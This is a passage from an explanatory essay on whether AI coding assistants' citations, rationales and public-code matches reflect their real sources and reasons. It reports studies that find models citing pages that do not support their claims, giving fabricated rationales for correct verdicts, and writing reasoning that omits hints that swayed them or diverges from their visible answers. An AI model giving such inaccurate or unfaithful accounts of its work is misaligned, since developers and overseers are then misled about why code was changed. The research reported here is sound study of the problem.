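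In one case, a human reviewer suggested setting a minimum and maximum length for a list of IDs. The rule kept this advice and added the reason that, without a maximum, queries, loops and external calls multiply with the length of the list and can slow down or overload the system. Two months later, a developer added an error notification inside a loop that ran once per record. Kleene cited the rule and commented that "the notification added here creates exactly this per-element external call". It later marked the comment as fixed.

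The objection is reasonable, since a loop over 10,000 faulty records could send 10,000 notifications. The rule also supports it by warning about external calls. But the human reviewer had asked only for two limits on a list, and Asada and colleagues found nothing in that discussion about the overhead of each call. If a tool cited the old discussion as the source of the new comment, the discussion would not support the objection. A developer who didn't open the link might think a colleague had already warned about this problem, when a model had written that part.

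Asada and colleagues examined 12 rules in this way. Later comments had cited 56 clauses from these rules as reasons. Only 2 of the clauses were explicit in the original discussions, 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had written, and 16 matched no passage that the researchers could find. A model divided the rules into clauses and classified each clause. One researcher then compared the results with the original discussions and agreed with the coding for 11 of the 12 rules. The rules are not a representative sample, because the researchers chose them from those that had led to both shown and withheld comments.

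The added content may still be correct. To see what it contributed, Asada and colleagues wrote 20 code changes based on five other rules. Ten contained a problem that a review should report. In the other ten, either the rule did not apply or the change fell under one of its exceptions. A model reviewed each change with no extra information, with the original discussion, or with the rule.

| Information given to the model | Problems fully reported (of 10) | Unwanted requests when the rule did not apply (of 5) | Unwanted requests when an exception applied (of 5) |
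|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Original discussion | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Rule | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The model found problems nearly as well with the original discussion as with the rule, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. In the two cases it caught only with the rule, it had described the underlying problem when given the discussion but left out a required detail. It could also generalize without a rule. After reading a one-sentence request to write out an abbreviated word, it objected to two different abbreviations, `bk` and `phone_num`, in new code.

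The rule may have helped the model recognize exceptions, but five cases are too few to tell. The researchers also wrote the cases while they could see the rules, which may have biased the results towards the rules. If the original discussion is almost as useful to the model, a tool could work from it directly and show it to the developer, who could then read what her colleague wrote.

### What a named rule shows

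Many review comments that name a rule request no change, so judging a rule by how often the reviewer names it could mislead a company. Asada and colleagues picked out 24 comments for close reading and also read the 79 others that named the 12 rules. Of those 79, 45 requested no change. In 27 of the 45, the reviewer wrote that the rule applied but put off the change or judged that the code already met the rule's aim. For example, one rule advised moving repeated code into a shared definition. One comment named this rule but requested no change because a note in the code and a linked issue already recorded the duplication.

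Naming a rule also doesn't show that the model needed it. Of the 103 comments, 98 also gave reasons that were not in the rule, and the model might have written some of those comments without the rule. As with links, the named rule may not faithfully show where the comment came from.

Asada and colleagues also followed every rule that was in place during at least one review between July and September 2026.

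| Stage | Rules | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| In place during at least one review | 464 | |
| Named as the basis of a comment | 259 (56%) | 1,799 |
| Named in a comment that Kleene did not withhold | 195 (42%) | 885 |
| Named in a comment with a recorded code change | 94 (20%) | 190 |

The biggest drop comes at the start, because 205 of the rules were never named in a comment. Kleene's records don't show whether the relevant situations never arose or Kleene failed to select the right rule. A recorded code change also doesn't mean that a developer agreed, because Kleene has an automatic mode that makes repairs itself. Developers made the decisions in 139 of the 190 cases.

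The study covers one company, and confidentiality prevents the researchers from releasing the data. They did not measure whether developers trusted comments that named a rule more than comments that didn't, or whether the comments were correct. The study is still good evidence that a source's content can change a lot before it appears in a suggestion.

### How often citations support the claim

There is more evidence on AI systems that search the web and write reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. It checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether the page supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77%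 of cases, depending on the model.

A reader who opens a link and glances at the page will therefore approve most bad citations too. In the receipt example, a link to `sendInvoice` would pass both of the easier checks even if that function had no null check.

Citations also supported the facts less often as the models did more research. For GPT-5.4, the share that did fell from 79% with at most two tool calls, such as web searches, to 17% with up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links stayed on topic, so the models seem to have found suitable pages but mixed up their contents. Coding agents may have a similar problem when they read many files, though this experiment did not test them.

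The method may make the citations look worse than they are. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even though it may have applied only to the last one. They also used a model to judge support, after calibrating it against human review, and it counted uncertain cases as unsupported.

Other studies found very different rates. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 68% for AI search engines and 31% to 79% for research agents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark with rates of 78% to 94% and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The systems, questions and scoring rules differ, so no single figure describes how reliable AI citations are. But in most of these tests, unsupported citations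 were common enough that a developer can't assume a cited source supports the suggestion.

Fewer measurements exist for code, and some show less than they seem to. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (Arafat, 2025) presents a system that answers questions about a project and cites specific lines of code. The system automatically checks that the cited lines overlap with code it has retrieved. This catches invented citations, such as one to lines 800 to 850 of a file that ends at line 664. Arafat reports 92% citation accuracy and no hallucinations, but the automatic check doesn't establish that the cited lines support the answer. If the system had retrieved the opening lines of `sendInvoice`, a citation to them would pass the check even if the answer described them incorrectly.

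### Whether the rationale is true

A rationale can be false even when the suggestion it defends is right. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether code contained a use-after-free flaw, in which a program uses memory it has already released. They gave the models 64 functions with such a flaw and the repaired version of each. Two security experts checked the explanations and found fabricated or unverifiable claims in about 60% of those that came with a correct verdict.

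In the researchers' main example, a code comment suggests that a function removes an entry, but the function removes only the entry's key from an index. The model relied on the comment and misidentified this as the point where the program released the memory. The program did have a use-after-free flaw, but it was several lines further down, so a developer who trusted the model's rationale would have changed the wrong line.

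In 44% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 5 supported its verdict with outside knowledge, such as entries in the public catalogue of known security flaws, and 61% of these claims were wrong. The other three models hardly ever cited such sources. A catalogue number looks like strong evidence to a developer, but she would need to look it up before relying on it.

These models were right only 46% to 60% of the time on a task where guessing would score 50%. Many of their correct verdicts must have been lucky, so their poor reasons are not surprising. The 60% figure probably overstates the problem for tasks that models do well.

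Coding agents did better in a study of harder but more typical work. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed the reasoning in 400 attempts by four open models to solve real programming tasks. They used a model to extract 76,537 checkable claims and compare them with the code, the task description and documentation. At least 9.6% of the claims were wrong. The error rate was 5.5% for claims about what the task required and 13.5% for claims about how the existing code behaved.

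Among the wrong claims that people checked, about one in nine referred to the wrong thing or to something that didn't exist. More often, the agent named a real function and misdescribed what it did. One agent added a method to validate some settings and claimed that the program would call it when loading them. But the program validated only the top-level sections, so it never called the method. A link to the new method would not have revealed the mistake, because it depended on how another part of the program worked.

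Of 188 failed patches, 127 could be traced to a wrong claim. When the researchers told the agent the correct fact just before it submitted its work and asked it to revise the patch, it fixed the related defect in 89% of cases, although other problems usually remained. However, wrong claims also appeared in 97% of the successful attempts, which often succeeded because the agent corrected itself later or the patch didn't depend on the claim. A developer who finds a false statement in a rationale has good reason to check the code that depends on it, but not to reject the whole patch.

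Developers do not usually see all of this reasoning. They are more likely to read a pull request description. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally had a similar meaning to their diffs, but a description can be similar and still be false. For the null check, "Guests without a customer record now get a receipt" is false, though it is similar to the true description, "Guests without a customer record no longer cause a crash."

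### Whether the rationale reflects what produced the answer

Even a true rationale may not be the model's real reason. Researchers often test this by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time.

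Something similar could happen with code. Suppose a colleague's bug report for `sendReceipt` ends with "I think we just need a null check". The assistant might propose a null check because of that sentence, but write a rationale about guest buyers. The developer would think the assistant had reached the same conclusion as her colleague independently, when it had only followed the colleague's guess.

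The explanation a model shows users can also differ from its earlier reasoning, which most developers don't see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which hints had misled open models. The reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55% of these cases, ranging from 20% to 95% across models.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation always leaves something out, and the steps it does include may still have affected the answer.

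In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a test closer to what a developer needs. A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Other models then predict its decision about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation.

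The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, accuracy rises by 9 points out of a possible 30, which gives a score of 30%. The 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, so a model's explanations seem to contain some information about how it decides. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them.

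None of these tasks involved code, but the same test would be easy to apply to code. If the rationale for the null check is faithful, the assistant should handle a missing customer the same way in other functions that read the customer's email address. A developer could check this with one such function.

It is also unclear how much improvements in models will help. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models gave more faithful explanations, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among commercial models. Developers cannot look up how faithful their own assistant's explanations are, because no leading AI company reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

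### Matches with public code

Some tools search for public code that resembles the suggestion instead of asking the model for its sources. Copilot logs the address of each matching file and its licence, if it finds one. Amazon Q has a similar log that also shows the matching code. According to Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works*, that assistant cites any source it quotes at length.

These matches show that a suggestion is similar to public code, but they don't show where it came from. The companies' own descriptions sometimes blur this distinction. *Code references*, the documentation for Kiro, another AWS coding tool, says that a suggestion may be similar to public code, but then describes the reference as the source that Kiro "used to generate" it. A suggestion can match code it wasn't generated from. For example, GitHub suggests testing Copilot's matching feature by prompting for FizzBuzz,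 a beginners' exercise that many people have solved in nearly the same way.

People also disagree with automatic measures of similarity. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* compared code from two older assistants with the code at the links they gave. In one case, the linked code had the same structure as the entire generated snippet, but the reviewers judged it unrelated because some names, values and comments differed.

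The links often did not lead to related code. Bing Copilot gave at least one link to related code for 66% of requests, and Gemini for only about 6%. The abstract describes the 66% as a share of links, but the detailed results show that only about a fifth of Bing Copilot's 1,006 links led to related code, so a developer might have to open several to find a useful one. *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) describes a Copilot extension meant to solve this problem. The extension searches the web for likely sources, filters out pages whose code is not similar enough, and shows the licence where it can.

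Checking licences is the best reason to use these tools. Some open-source licences, called copyleft licences, require anyone who distributes software containing the licensed code to share their own code on the same terms. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) found that GPT-4 was unlikely to return copyleft code for a single request, but that the risk could grow if more of the surrounding code already matched a copyleft project. A match can alert a developer to this risk even if the model wasn't trained on that file.

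The absence of a match is weaker evidence because GitHub does not search private projects or code hosted elsewhere, updates its index only every few months, and does not check suggestions that the developer has altered.

When GitHub announced the feature, it also presented matches as a reason for trust, writing in its *Preview* (2022) that a developer who saw them would "almost certainly gain confidence that this fragment is appropriate to use". A match in a well-maintained project may be a reason to read that project's code and documentation. But programmers copy mistakes too, and code that is right for one project can be wrong for another.
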